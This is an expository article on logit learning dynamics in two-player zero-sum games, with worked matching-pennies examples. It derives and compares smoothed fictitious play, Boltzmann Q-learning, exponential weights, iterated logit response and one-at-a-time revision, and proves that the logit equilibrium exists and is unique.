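# Logit learning in two-player zero-sum games: convergence, cycling and rest points

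## Zero-sum games, logit choice and the vocabulary of dynamics

A zero-sum game is a contest in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. Logit learning is a family of models of how two players behave when they play such a game repeatedly. Each player tracks the payoffs of the available actions, chooses the better ones more often without entirely abandoning the worse ones, and adjusts as new payoffs come in. Economists use these models to describe how people behave in experiments, and mathematicians study them as systems that change over time. The main question is whether play settles on a fixed pair of strategies or cycles forever. If it settles, that pair may be some distance from the play that game theory recommends.

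### Matching pennies and the minimax equilibrium

Matching pennies is the smallest interesting zero-sum game. Two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up. If the coins match, the row player wins 1 from the column player; if they differ, the column player wins 1 from the row player. The row player's payoffs form a matrix, A:

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | +1 | −1 |
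| Row: tails | −1 | +1 |

In a larger game, the row player has n actions and the column player has m. When they choose row i and column j, the row player receives aᵢⱼ and the column player receives −aᵢⱼ, so a single matrix with entries aᵢⱼ gives both players' payoffs.

A player who always shows heads loses to anyone who notices, so players have a reason to randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action, written x for the row player and y for the column player. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. The row player's average payoff is xᵀAy, and the vector Ay lists the average payoff of each row against y. If the column player shows heads 60% of the time, so that y = (0.6, 0.4), heads earns the row player 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average and tails earns −0.2.

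Each player's strategy puts a limit on what the other can get. Against x, the column player can hold the row player down to the smallest entry of Aᵀx (the average payoffs to the row player, column by column). Against y, the row player can get at most the largest entry of Ay. The inequality from which Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, starts puts the two limits in order:

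minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ ≤ xᵀAy ≤ maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that for some pair of strategies (x, y), the lowest expected payoff the first player can get by playing x equals the highest that player can get against y. This common payoff is the value of the game. The pair is a minimax equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, both players show heads half the time at equilibrium, and the value is 0.

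Away from equilibrium the two ends differ, and the gap between them is the exploitability, the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to a best response. Suppose y stays at (0.6, 0.4) and the row player shows heads 70% of the time. The row player averages 0.08 and could get 0.2 by always showing heads, a gain of 0.12. The column player averages −0.08 and could get 0.4 by always showing tails, a gain of 0.48, so the exploitability is 0.6. Exploitability is zero exactly at the minimax equilibria, so it is a convenient measure of how far a pair of strategies falls short of one.

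### Where the question came from

The study of repeated play began as a way to compute equilibria. Brown (1949), in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, presented several dynamical systems whose steady states solve a matrix game. A 1951 article by Brown became the standard reference for one such procedure, fictitious play, in which each player always chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. Robinson proved that in zero-sum games these averages approach equilibrium, but the choices themselves cannot approach a mixed equilibrium. A best response is nearly always a single action, and as Berger (2005) notes in *Brown’s Original Fictitious Play*, a sequence of single actions can converge only by becoming constant, so its limit must be a pure equilibrium, which some games, such as matching pennies, do not have. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning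 Mixed Equilibria*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1993, objected that players who jump between pure strategies in ever longer cycles have not learned to play a mixed strategy. They added a small random shock to each player's payoffs in each round, which only that player sees. The player still strictly prefers one action each time, but the choice looks random to the opponent. They proved that play close to fictitious play then converges with probability one in games where each player has two actions and the only equilibrium is mixed. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, asked which strategies remain consistent with each other when both players make errors, and fitted the resulting equilibrium to experimental data. Its logit version is called the logit equilibrium.

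### Logit choice

Logit choice is the most common way to model such errors. A player who faces payoffs u₁, …, uₙ chooses action i with probability

Lᵢ(u) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Many writers use its inverse, the precision β = 1/τ. For the row player u is Ay, and for the column player it is −Aᵀx.

The row player facing y = (0.6, 0.4) has expected payoffs of 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails. At τ = 1 the two exponentials are e^0.2 = 1.221 and e^−0.2 = 0.819, so the row player shows heads with probability 1.221/2.040, or about 60%. At τ = 0.1 they are e² = 7.389 and e⁻² = 0.135, and the probability of heads rises to 98%. As τ goes to zero the choice becomes a best response, and as τ grows it approaches a 50–50 choice. Only the ratio of payoff to temperature enters the formula, so doubling every payoff in A has the same effect as halving τ,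 and a temperature is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the payoffs.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea behind logit choice to psychologists who asked people which of two lights or sounds was more intense and found that the answers became erratic when the difference was small. The simplest rule from that work, due to Duncan Luce, makes each option's probability proportional to its intensity. If payoffs replace intensities, the rule fails when a payoff is negative, as half of them are in matching pennies. Adding the same constant to every payoff also changes the probabilities, even though the game is strategically the same. The exponentials in the logit formula fix both problems.

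### Two derivations of the same formula

One derivation starts from random payoffs. Suppose that action i is worth uᵢ + εᵢ to the player, who sees both terms and takes the best total. Let the shocks be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, under which a shock lies below z with probability exp(−exp(−z/τ)). Action i wins if εⱼ < εᵢ + uᵢ − uⱼ for every other j. Hold εᵢ at z, multiply together the probabilities that each of the other actions falls short, and average over z. The substitution s = exp(−z/τ) turns the average into an easy integral:

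P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−s Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)) ds = 1 / Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)

Multiplying top and bottom by exp(uᵢ/τ) gives the logit formula. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, whose long right tail makes large favourable shocks more common than large unfavourable ones. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024), in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, replaced this distribution with its mirror image and found that the two models make identical predictions when there are two options but differ more as options are added. Data from a game with ten actions might therefore distinguish the models, but data from matching pennies, where each player has two actions, could not.

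The other derivation has no random payoffs in it. Let the player choose the whole list of probabilities p so as to maximise

p·u + τH(p), where H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero for a pure strategy and largest for the uniform one. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the derivatives with respect to each pᵢ must equal a common constant at the maximum. This gives uᵢ − τ ln pᵢ = constant, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(uᵢ/τ), which is logit choice. In the example at τ = 1, showing heads every time scores 0.2, an even split scores 0.693 and the logit choice of 60% heads scores 0.713. At τ = 0.1 the same three options score 0.2, 0.069 and 0.202, with the logit choice now nearly pure. In *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004) suggest reading the entropy term as a control cost, since an even split is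 easy to carry out and a strategy that calls for one action exactly once in 999 rounds is hard.

The agreement between noise and cost extends beyond logit choice. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that every choice rule that comes from random payoff shocks also comes from maximising p·u − V(p) for some fixed cost V, provided the shocks have a positive density everywhere, do not depend on the payoffs, and are smooth enough that the choice probabilities vary smoothly too. The cost is then strictly convex and becomes infinitely steep as any probability goes to zero. Their proof uses the fact that a small rise in the payoff of action j lowers the probability of action i by exactly as much as the same rise for i lowers the probability of j. Because of this symmetry, the choice probabilities are the partial derivatives of a single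 convex function of the payoffs, and V is the Legendre transform of that function. For logit choice, V is −τH.

Hofbauer and Sandholm show that the converse fails for the cost V(p) = −Σᵢ ln pᵢ in games with four or more actions. Under any random shocks, when the payoffs of two rival actions both rise, some of the shocks that would make a player switch from action i to one rival would also make them switch to the other. Together the rivals therefore take less probability from i than the sum of what each would take alone. Under the logarithmic cost, they take more than that sum when i and both rivals are all very unlikely, which requires a fourth action to hold the remaining probability. (Hofbauer and Hopkins require five actions when they cite the result, but the original proof needs only four.) With two actions, as in matching pennies, the two families coincide. A theorem that holds for every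 cost of this kind is stronger than one that holds for every smooth random-noise rule, since it covers those rules too. Hofbauer and Sandholm also show that logit choice is the only rule in either family that gives each action a weight depending only on its own payoff and then divides by the total, as Luce's rule does.

### Trajectories, rest points and stability

A learning rule needs a notion of state because it describes how each decision follows from the last, whereas a choice rule describes a single decision. In matching pennies, the state can be a pair of numbers, each player's current probability of heads. It is then a point in a square with the minimax equilibrium at the centre. The trajectory is the path the state follows from a given start. Some rules update the state once per round. Others are flows, in which a differential equation gives the state's direction and speed at every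 instant. A flow is the usual approximation to learning in very small steps.

A rest point is a state that the learning rule leaves unchanged. For many rules that use logit choice, it is the logit equilibrium. A rest point need not attract other trajectories. It is stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close, asymptotically stable if they also converge to it, and globally asymptotically stable if, in addition, every trajectory converges to it. In *Stability of mixed-strategy-based iterative logit quantal response dynamics in game theory*, players repeatedly apply the logit formula to each other's strategies. Every logit equilibrium is a fixed point of this process, but only some are stable.

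Play in zero-sum games tends to circle. In matching pennies, when the column player leans towards heads, the row player follows to match. The column player then shifts to tails to escape, and the row player follows again. If the state turns around the rest point at a steady speed, its long-run behaviour depends only on r, its distance from that point.

If the distance r from the rest point shrinks, for example at the rate dr/dt = −r, the trajectory spirals in and play settles. If dr/dt = 0, play repeats for ever on a circle set by the starting point, and a small push moves it permanently to a neighbouring circle. If dr/dt = r(R − r) for a fixed R > 0, the circle of radius R is a limit cycle, and play returns to it after a small push. The rest point still exists but repels nearby trajectories. From any other starting point inside the circle, play winds outwards to the cycle, and from outside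 it winds inwards.

A trajectory is recurrent if it returns infinitely often to every neighbourhood of its starting point, even if it never hits that point exactly. For example, two clock hands whose speeds have an irrational ratio never repeat a joint position, but they come back arbitrarily close to every earlier one. Closed orbits are the simplest recurrent trajectories. A spiral towards a rest point is not recurrent, because it eventually stays away from its starting point.

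In chaos, trajectories stay within bounds but nearby starting points separate exponentially. If the gap doubles in each unit of time, a difference of one millionth grows to the size of the whole state space in about twenty units. Although the rule is deterministic, predicting play far ahead would require knowing the starting point with impossible precision. A smooth flow on a flat square cannot be chaotic, so chaos in matching pennies requires either discrete time steps or a state with more than two variables. Rock-paper-scissors already has four, two for each player.

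These descriptions leave out chance, but actual players draw their actions at random, and a small amount of randomness can change long-run behavior. Hofbauer and Sandholm give the example of a flow that moves clockwise round a circle and stops at one point, so every trajectory ends there. If small random jumps are added, the state eventually jumps past that point and keeps going round the circle. Their analysis of random play therefore uses chain recurrent states, which are states to which a trajectory can return with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. These include rest points, closed orbits and chaotic orbits.

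The last iterate is the strategy that a player uses now, and the time average is the average of all the player's strategies so far. On a closed orbit that turns at a steady speed, the time average tends to the centre while the last iterate never gets any nearer. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) calls convergence of the averages the weak sense of learning an equilibrium, and adapts fictitious play so that the strategies of each period converge as well. Fudenberg and Kreps report that under ordinary fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, the averages go to one third for each action. Two players who mixed independently in those proportions would tie in a third of all rounds, but under fictitious play the share of ties falls to zero from most starting points.

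## Five learning rules that use logit choice

The logit formula turns a list of payoffs into a list of probabilities, but it doesn't specify which payoffs to use. A player could calculate them from the opponent's past actions, average or sum the payoffs from past rounds, or consider only what the opponent is doing now. These choices produce different learning rules, and whether play settles depends on the choice. Papers also name the rules inconsistently. "Logit dynamics" means a differential equation in some papers and a random process on pairs of actions in others, and "Q-learning" and "exponential weights" sometimes refer to the same rule and sometimes to different ones.

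### Smoothed fictitious play

In smoothed fictitious play, the row player counts how often the column player has chosen each action and divides the counts by the number of rounds to get a vector z of m frequencies. The row player then computes Az, the average payoff of each row against z, and draws an action with probabilities L(Az). The column player does the same with the row player's frequencies, w, and draws from L(−Aᵀw). Each player must know the payoff matrix and see the opponent's action after every round.

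Suppose the column player has shown heads in six of the first ten rounds of matching pennies. At τ = 1 the row player shows heads with probability 60%, as in the earlier example. If the column player shows tails in round 11, the frequency of heads falls from 0.6 to 0.545. After 600 heads in 1,000 rounds, showing tails in the next round would lower it only to 0.599.

The logit dynamic describes the average motion of these frequencies. Let ζ be the vector with a 1 for the column player's action in round t + 1 and 0 everywhere else. The new frequencies are

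zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + (ζ − zₜ)/(t + 1)

The column player draws ζ with probabilities L(−Aᵀwₜ), so the expected change in z is (L(−Aᵀwₜ) − zₜ)/(t + 1). By the same argument, the expected change in w is (L(Azₜ) − wₜ)/(t + 1). The factor 1/(t + 1) is the same for both players, so it affects the speed of the motion and leaves its direction alone. Hofbauer and Sandholm absorb it into a new clock, which advances by 1/(t + 1) in round t + 1. On that clock the expected motion is

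w' = L(Az) − w, z' = L(−Aᵀw) − z

Hofbauer and Hopkins write the same flow as x' = L(Ay) − x, y' = L(−Aᵀx) − y. Here x and y are the averages of the players' past play, and L(Ay) and L(−Aᵀx) are their current probabilities.

The new clock slows relative to the rounds because the sum of the steps 1/t grows like ln t. Going from round 100 to 272 takes as much clock time as going from round 1,000 to 2,718. If the distance from the averages to a rest point shrinks like e^(−cs) in clock time s, it shrinks only like t^(−c) in rounds.

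Smoothing also makes the flow easier to study. A best response jumps from one action to another when their payoffs cross, and Hofbauer and Sandholm note that the flow towards exact best responses can have several trajectories from the same starting point. The logit dynamic has exactly one trajectory from each starting point because L is smooth. How closely random play follows this expected motion is a separate question.

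### Boltzmann Q-learning

Q-learning comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices from the rewards it receives. In a repeated matrix game it takes a simple form. The row player keeps one number, Qᵢ, for each row and after each round updates it by

Qᵢ(t + 1) = Qᵢ(t) + α[rᵢ(t) − Qᵢ(t)]

Here rᵢ is the payoff of action i, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. "Boltzmann" refers to the choice rule, which is logit choice with the Q-values as payoffs. The player doesn't need to know the payoff matrix, or even that there is an opponent.

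The Q-values are discounted averages. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, show that in continuous time, starting from zero,

Qᵢ(t) = α ∫₀ᵗ e^(−αs) rᵢ(t − s) ds

At α = 0.01, the weight on a payoff halves about every 69 rounds.

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derive a flow from this rule by splitting time into short intervals. Within an interval the player holds the probabilities fixed, samples actions and averages the payoffs of each one, then updates the Q-values once. (A player who updates only the action just chosen needs a correction to get the same flow.) As the intervals shrink, rᵢ becomes the expected payoff (Ay)ᵢ and the update becomes

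Qᵢ' = α[(Ay)ᵢ − Qᵢ]

The next step is to eliminate the Q-values. Logit choice gives ln xᵢ = Qᵢ/τ − ln Σₖ exp(Qₖ/τ), and differentiating this with respect to time gives

xᵢ'/xᵢ = (1/τ)[Qᵢ' − Σₖ xₖQₖ']

Substituting the equation for Q' yields

xᵢ'/xᵢ = (α/τ)[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay − (Qᵢ − Σₖ xₖQₖ)]

Logit choice also implies Qᵢ − Qₖ = τ ln(xᵢ/xₖ), so the inner bracket equals τ(ln xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ) and the Q-values drop out. Measuring time in units of τ/α removes the factor in front:

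xᵢ' = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay − τ(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)]

The payoff terms alone give the replicator dynamic, in which an action's probability grows in proportion to its advantage over the player's average payoff. The logarithmic terms push the strategy towards uniform by raising the probability of rare actions and lowering that of common ones. At a rest point with every action in use, the bracket is zero for every i, so (Ay)ᵢ − τ ln xᵢ is the same for all actions and x is the logit response to y. Kianercy and Galstyan show that, against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the flow steadily increases the row player's average payoff plus τ times the entropy, the quantity that logit choice maximises. When both players learn, each one's quantity changes as the other moves, so this argument does not prove that play settles.

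One unit of the new time lasts τ/α rounds, so at α = 0.01 it lasts 100 rounds when τ = 1 but only 10 when τ = 0.1. The logarithmic terms shrink the log-ratios ln(xᵢ/xₖ) at rate τ per new unit, which is α per round at every temperature. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) measures time in units of 1/α instead, so the payoff terms carry a factor 1/τ and the logarithmic terms carry none. If the players have different temperatures, the same time unit works for both only when α/τ is the same for each. Kianercy and Galstyan's equations with two temperatures implicitly require this condition.

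Leonardos and colleagues observe that the flow becomes the replicator dynamic when τ = 0, and also that a player whose temperature approaches zero plays a best response to the Q-values. Both statements hold because they apply on different time scales. One unit of the rescaled time lasts τ/α rounds. At low temperatures this is too short for old payoffs to fade, so play follows the replicator dynamic. Over 1/α rounds old payoffs do fade, and the player is then close to a best response to the opponent's recent average play.

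### The two rules as one system

Smoothed fictitious play and Boltzmann Q-learning are the same dynamical system when players see the payoffs of all their actions, although the first is formulated in terms of beliefs and the second in terms of rewards.

To see this, let z be the discounted average of the column player's strategy, with the same learning rate α that the row player uses for payoffs, so that z' = α(y − z). Multiplying by A gives

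(Az)' = α(Ay − Az)

This is the equation for Q, so the difference between Q and Az shrinks like e^(−αt), and if the two start equal they stay equal. The step relies on payoffs being linear in the opponent's strategy, so that an action's average payoff equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. *Accelerating Nash Equilibrium Convergence in Monte Carlo Settings* (2023) uses the same identity with equal weights to speed up fictitious play, since a program can keep a running average of payoffs.

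With Q = Az, the row player's strategy is x = L(Az). If the column player learns in the same way, then y = L(−Aᵀw), where w is the discounted average of x. The averages follow

w' = α[L(Az) − w], z' = α[L(−Aᵀw) − z]

which is the logit dynamic with time in units of 1/α. The strategies x and y, which are the logit responses to those averages, follow the Q-learning flow. If a trajectory of the averages converges to a rest point, the strategies converge to the same point, because there x = w and y = z.

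The two calculations agree in the following step of matching pennies, with τ = 1 and α = 0.1. Suppose the averages are 70% heads for the row player and 60% heads for the column player. The row player's Q-values are then 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails, and the column player's are −0.4 and 0.4. The row player shows heads with probability 60% and the column player with probability 31%. Against 31% heads, showing heads earns the row player −0.38 on average, so the Q-value of heads moves a tenth of the way from 0.2 to −0.38 and becomes 0.142. A fictitious player would move the estimate of the column player's heads from 0.6 to 0.571, and the payoff of heads against 57.1% heads is also 0.142. Either way, the row player next shows heads with probability 57%.

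Fictitious play and Q-learning differ in what the player must store and see. If the row player has two actions and the column player has 100, the row player stores 100 frequencies in fictitious play but only two numbers in Q-learning. The Q-values do not reveal the opponent's frequencies, since many different frequencies can give the same pair of payoffs, but logit choice does not require that information. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) notes that players who cannot see their opponent's actions cannot form beliefs as in fictitious play, but could still compute a best response if they knew the payoff of each action.

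Gao and Pavel (2018), in *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games*, describe what a player must observe to follow the discounted rule in discrete steps. Following it exactly requires seeing the opponent's mixed strategy, which is rarely possible because opponents reveal only their actions. A player who sees the opponent's action can calculate what each of their own actions would have earned, and these payoffs are right on average. A player who sees only the payoff of the action they chose can divide it by the probability of choosing that action, which is also right on average but noisier.

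The weighting of past play affects how fast the averages move and how noisy they are. Under plain averages, a new observation moves z by 1/(t + 1) of the gap between z and that observation, so after 10,000 rounds a single action hardly matters. With constant α, every observation moves z by the same fraction of the gap, so random play keeps disturbing the averages indefinitely. Both versions have the same expected direction of motion.

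### Exponential weights

With exponential weights, the row player adds (Ay)ᵢ to the running total Sᵢ after each round, never discounting past payoffs, and then plays L(S). Equivalently, the player multiplies the probability of each action i by exp((Ay)ᵢ/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one, which is why the rule is also called multiplicative weights.

In continuous time S' = Ay, and the differentiation used for Q-learning gives

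xᵢ' = (1/τ) xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

This is the replicator dynamic, and it runs faster at lower temperatures. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) derives it from the same rule, which the paper calls exponential learning.

Exponential weights and Q-learning make the same random choice from their scores, yet only Q-learning has the logarithmic terms that pull play towards uniform. Those terms come from discounting. Suppose the totals decay at rate κ, so that S' = Ay − κS. The flow becomes

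xᵢ' = (1/τ) xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay − κτ(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)]

With κ = 0 the extra terms vanish. With a discount rate κ > 0 the totals settle at Ay/κ, and the player's strategy is the logit response at temperature κτ instead of τ. A player who forgets slowly therefore ends up closer to a best response than the logit response at temperature τ would be. In Boltzmann Q-learning, the learning rate α multiplies the payoff as well as the decay, so it cancels at rest, which is why Gao and Pavel choose this form.

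The notation is also confusing because T has two meanings. In *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013), T is the discount rate, and setting T = 0 gives back exponential weights and the replicator dynamic. Kianercy and Galstyan use T for the temperature. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) compares discounting to a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and damps fast ones, placed between the payoffs and the scores.

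Exponential weights never discounts past payoffs, so against an opponent with a fixed strategy it comes to play the best response almost all the time. Suppose the column player in matching pennies always shows heads 60% of the time, so that heads earns the row player 0.4 more per round than tails. A Q-learner at τ = 1 settles at 60% heads. With exponential weights at the same temperature, starting from an even split, the total payoffs of heads and tails differ by 4 after ten rounds, and the probability of heads is 98%. After 20 rounds it is 99.97%. A higher temperature slows this but doesn't prevent it. When the opponent learns too, each player's totals keep shifting in response to the other's play, and play circles the minimax equilibrium.

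Exponential weights is also a kind of fictitious play. The total payoff after t rounds is t times the average payoff, so applying logit choice to totals at temperature τ is the same as applying it to averages at temperature τ/t. The smooth fictitious play in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) is an intermediate rule. It applies logit choice to average payoffs with a precision that grows roughly like √t, which often suits convergence proofs. If precision starts at 1, then after 100 rounds it is still 1 under ordinary smoothed fictitious play, about 10 under the √t version and 100 under exponential weights.

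### Iterated logit response

In iterated logit response, neither player averages anything. Both jump at once to the logit response to the other's last mixed strategy:

xₜ₊₁ = L(Ayₜ), yₜ₊₁ = L(−Aᵀxₜ)

Each player must know the payoff matrix and the opponent's current probabilities, so the rule is more natural as a way to compute an equilibrium than as a description of how people play. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) notes that a player who cannot see the opponent's mixed strategy can estimate it from past actions. If the estimate is the average of all past actions, the result is smoothed fictitious play.

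The rule is closely related to the logit dynamic. A computer that simulates the logit dynamic in steps of size h sets

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + h[L(Ayₜ) − xₜ]

and does the same for y. With h = 1 the old strategy cancels and only the response remains. The two processes therefore have the same rest points, the logit equilibria, but they can behave differently away from them. Start matching pennies at τ = 1 with 70% heads for the row player and 60% for the column player. One round later the probabilities are 60% and 31%, and after another they are 32% and 40%. Both players have already passed the midpoint. At lower temperatures the jumps overshoot by more, and play can cycle for ever even though the logit dynamic converges in the same game.

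### One-at-a-time revision

The state of the remaining rule is a pair of actions, one for each player, rather than mixed strategies. At each step, one player, chosen at random with equal probability, draws a new action by logit choice against the opponent's current action, which stays the same. A revising row player who faces column j chooses row i with probability proportional to exp(aᵢⱼ/τ).

The state is the current pair of actions, and the probabilities for the next pair depend only on that state, so the process is a Markov chain. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010), in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*, point out that any pair can follow any other after enough steps. Play therefore never settles permanently on one pair, and the chain has a unique long-run distribution over pairs, whatever the starting pair.

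Matching pennies has four action pairs, HH, HT, TT and TH, with the row player's action written first. From HH the column player wants to switch, which leads to HT. Then the row player wants to switch, which leads to TT, and two more switches lead through TH back to HH. A revising player picks the winning action with probability b = 1/(1 + e^(−2/τ)). At each step the chain moves forward round this cycle with probability b/2, moves backward with probability (1 − b)/2 and stays with probability 1/2. At τ = 1 these probabilities are 44%, 6% and 50%.

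Auletta and colleagues calculate that the long-run distribution gives each pair probability 1/4 at every temperature. The probabilities of moving to any given pair from each of the four pairs sum to one, so a uniform distribution stays uniform after each step. The chain also converges quickly. After three steps, the probability of any set of pairs is within 7/16 of its long-run value, whatever the temperature.

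The logit equilibrium of matching pennies also gives each pair probability 1/4, since both players show heads half the time. The long-run frequencies therefore agree, but the order of play differs. When players mix independently at the logit equilibrium, every pair is equally likely to follow HH. Under one-at-a-time revision at τ = 1, the next change after HH leads to HT 88% of the time, so an observer who knew the rule could predict much of the play.

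With unequal payoffs the frequencies differ as well. Raise the row player's win at HH from 1 to 3, and the column player's loss with it, and keep τ = 1. At the minimax equilibrium of this game, both players show heads a third of the time. A revising row player picks heads with probability 98.2% against heads and 11.9% against tails. A revising column player picks heads with probability 1.8% against heads and 88.1% against tails. Let X and Y be the long-run shares of heads for the row and column player. Each share must equal the average probability with which that player picks heads when revising:

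X = 0.982Y + 0.119(1 − Y), Y = 0.018X + 0.881(1 − X)

The solution is X = 50.4% and Y = 44.6%. The logit equilibrium has 46.6% and 31.1%.

The gap arises because logit choice is not linear, so it matters whether averaging comes before or after the response. In the chain, players respond to single actions, and the long run averages those responses. At a logit equilibrium, each player averages the payoffs over the opponent's mixed strategy and then responds once. The gap remains as the temperature τ falls to zero, where the logit equilibrium approaches the minimax shares of one third but the chain's shares approach one half. The best reply to a single action depends only on which payoff is larger, so the size of the win at HH no longer matters.

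*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) gives an explicit formula for the long-run distribution in potential games, but no simple formula exists for zero-sum games generally. In a potential game, a single function of the players' actions changes by exactly what a player gains or loses by switching. Matching pennies has no such function, because the player who switches gains 2 at every step of the cycle from HH back to HH, and no function can rise at every step of a cycle.

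Some terms in this literature are easy to confuse. Auletta and colleagues call the chain "logit dynamics", and *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) calls the chain's long-run distribution the "logit equilibrium". That distribution is over pairs of actions, whereas the logit equilibrium of McKelvey and Palfrey is a pair of mixed strategies.

### The rules side by side

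The comparison below takes the row player's side. The column player's equations have −Aᵀx in place of Ay and y in place of x.

| Rule | Memory | Information needed | Flow equation or update | Rest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed fictitious play | Average of the opponent's past actions, z | Payoff matrix and the opponent's action each round | w' = L(Az) − w, where w is the row player's own average play | Logit equilibrium |
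| Boltzmann Q-learning | Discounted average payoff of each own action, Q | Payoffs of own actions | xᵢ' = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay − τ(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)], time in units of τ/α | Logit equilibrium |
| Exponential weights | Running total payoff of each own action, S | Payoffs of own actions | xᵢ' = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay], time in units of τ | Minimax equilibria, plus other pairs at which all actions in use earn the same, such as any pair of pure strategies |
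| Iterated logit response | None beyond the last round | Payoff matrix and the opponent's last mixed strategy | No flow: xₜ₊₁ = L(Ayₜ) | Logit equilibrium |
| One-at-a-time revision | None beyond the current pair of actions | Payoff matrix and the opponent's current action | No flow: a revising player facing column j picks row i with probability proportional to exp(aᵢⱼ/τ) | None; a long-run distribution over action pairs, which can differ from the logit equilibrium |

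## The logit equilibrium as the rest point

The logit equilibrium, which is the rest point of three of the five learning rules, solves two equations:

x = L(Ay), y = L(−Aᵀx)

The logit equilibrium equations rarely have a closed-form solution, because each player's probabilities appear in the other's exponentials. But in a zero-sum game they have exactly one solution at every positive temperature, and a short calculation bounds its distance from minimax play.

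### A worked game

In matching pennies the logit and minimax equilibria coincide. A less symmetric game separates them:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

Let x₁ and y₁ be the probabilities that the row and column players choose their first actions. The expected payoff is 3y₁ − 1 for row 1 and 1 − 2y₁ for row 2. These are equal at y₁ = 0.4, and by the same calculation the columns are equally good at x₁ = 0.4. The minimax equilibrium is therefore (0.4, 0.4), and the value of the game is 0.2.

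The logit equations depend only on the payoff differences, 5y₁ − 2 for the row player and 2 − 5x₁ for the column player:

x₁ = 1/(1 + exp((2 − 5y₁)/τ)), y₁ = 1/(1 + exp((5x₁ − 2)/τ))

In the first equation x₁ rises with y₁, and in the second y₁ falls as x₁ rises, so the two curves cross once. The table below gives the numerical solutions. Its last column is an upper bound on exploitability, derived below.

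| τ | x₁ | y₁ | Exploitability | τ(ln 2 + ln 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.518 | 0.471 | 0.447 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.195 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.380 | 0.139 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.032 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

The table's entries for τ = 1 are easy to check. When y₁ = 0.391, the row player earns 0.173 on average from row 1 and 0.218 from row 2, so logit choice gives row 1 probability 0.489. When x₁ = 0.489, the column player loses 0.466 on average with column 1 and 0.023 with column 2, so logit choice gives column 1 probability 0.391. The column player could gain 0.173 by always choosing column 2, and the row player could gain 0.022 by always choosing row 2.

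Noise pulls both players towards an even split, but each player also responds to the other's deviation from minimax. As the row player's probability rises above 0.4, column 1 becomes worse for the column player, who plays it less often. At τ = 1.233 the equilibrium is (0.5, 0.4), where the column player has the minimax probability and the row player chooses at random. A player's closeness to the minimax strategy is therefore a poor guide to that player's precision.

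### Existence and uniqueness

A logit equilibrium exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point. The set here contains all pairs of mixed strategies, and the continuous map sends (x, y) to (L(Ay), L(−Aᵀx)). Any fixed point of this map is a logit equilibrium, and it gives every action a positive probability because exponentials are positive. The same argument works in any finite game, zero-sum or not.

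Uniqueness needs the zero-sum structure. The proof uses the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are equal. Suppose that (x, y) and (x̂, ŷ) are both logit equilibria at temperature τ. Taking logarithms of the row player's equations and subtracting gives

τ(ln xᵢ − ln x̂ᵢ) = (A(y − ŷ))ᵢ + c

where c is the same for every row. Multiply by xᵢ − x̂ᵢ and add over the rows. The constant drops out, because both strategies sum to one, and the left side becomes a sum of two divergences:

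τ[KL(x‖x̂) + KL(x̂‖x)] = (x − x̂)·A(y − ŷ)

The column player's payoffs have the opposite sign, so the same steps give

τ[KL(y‖ŷ) + KL(ŷ‖y)] = −(x − x̂)·A(y − ŷ)

Adding the two equations cancels the payoffs and leaves τ times the sum of four divergences equal to zero. None of the four can be negative, so all are zero and the two equilibria are the same.

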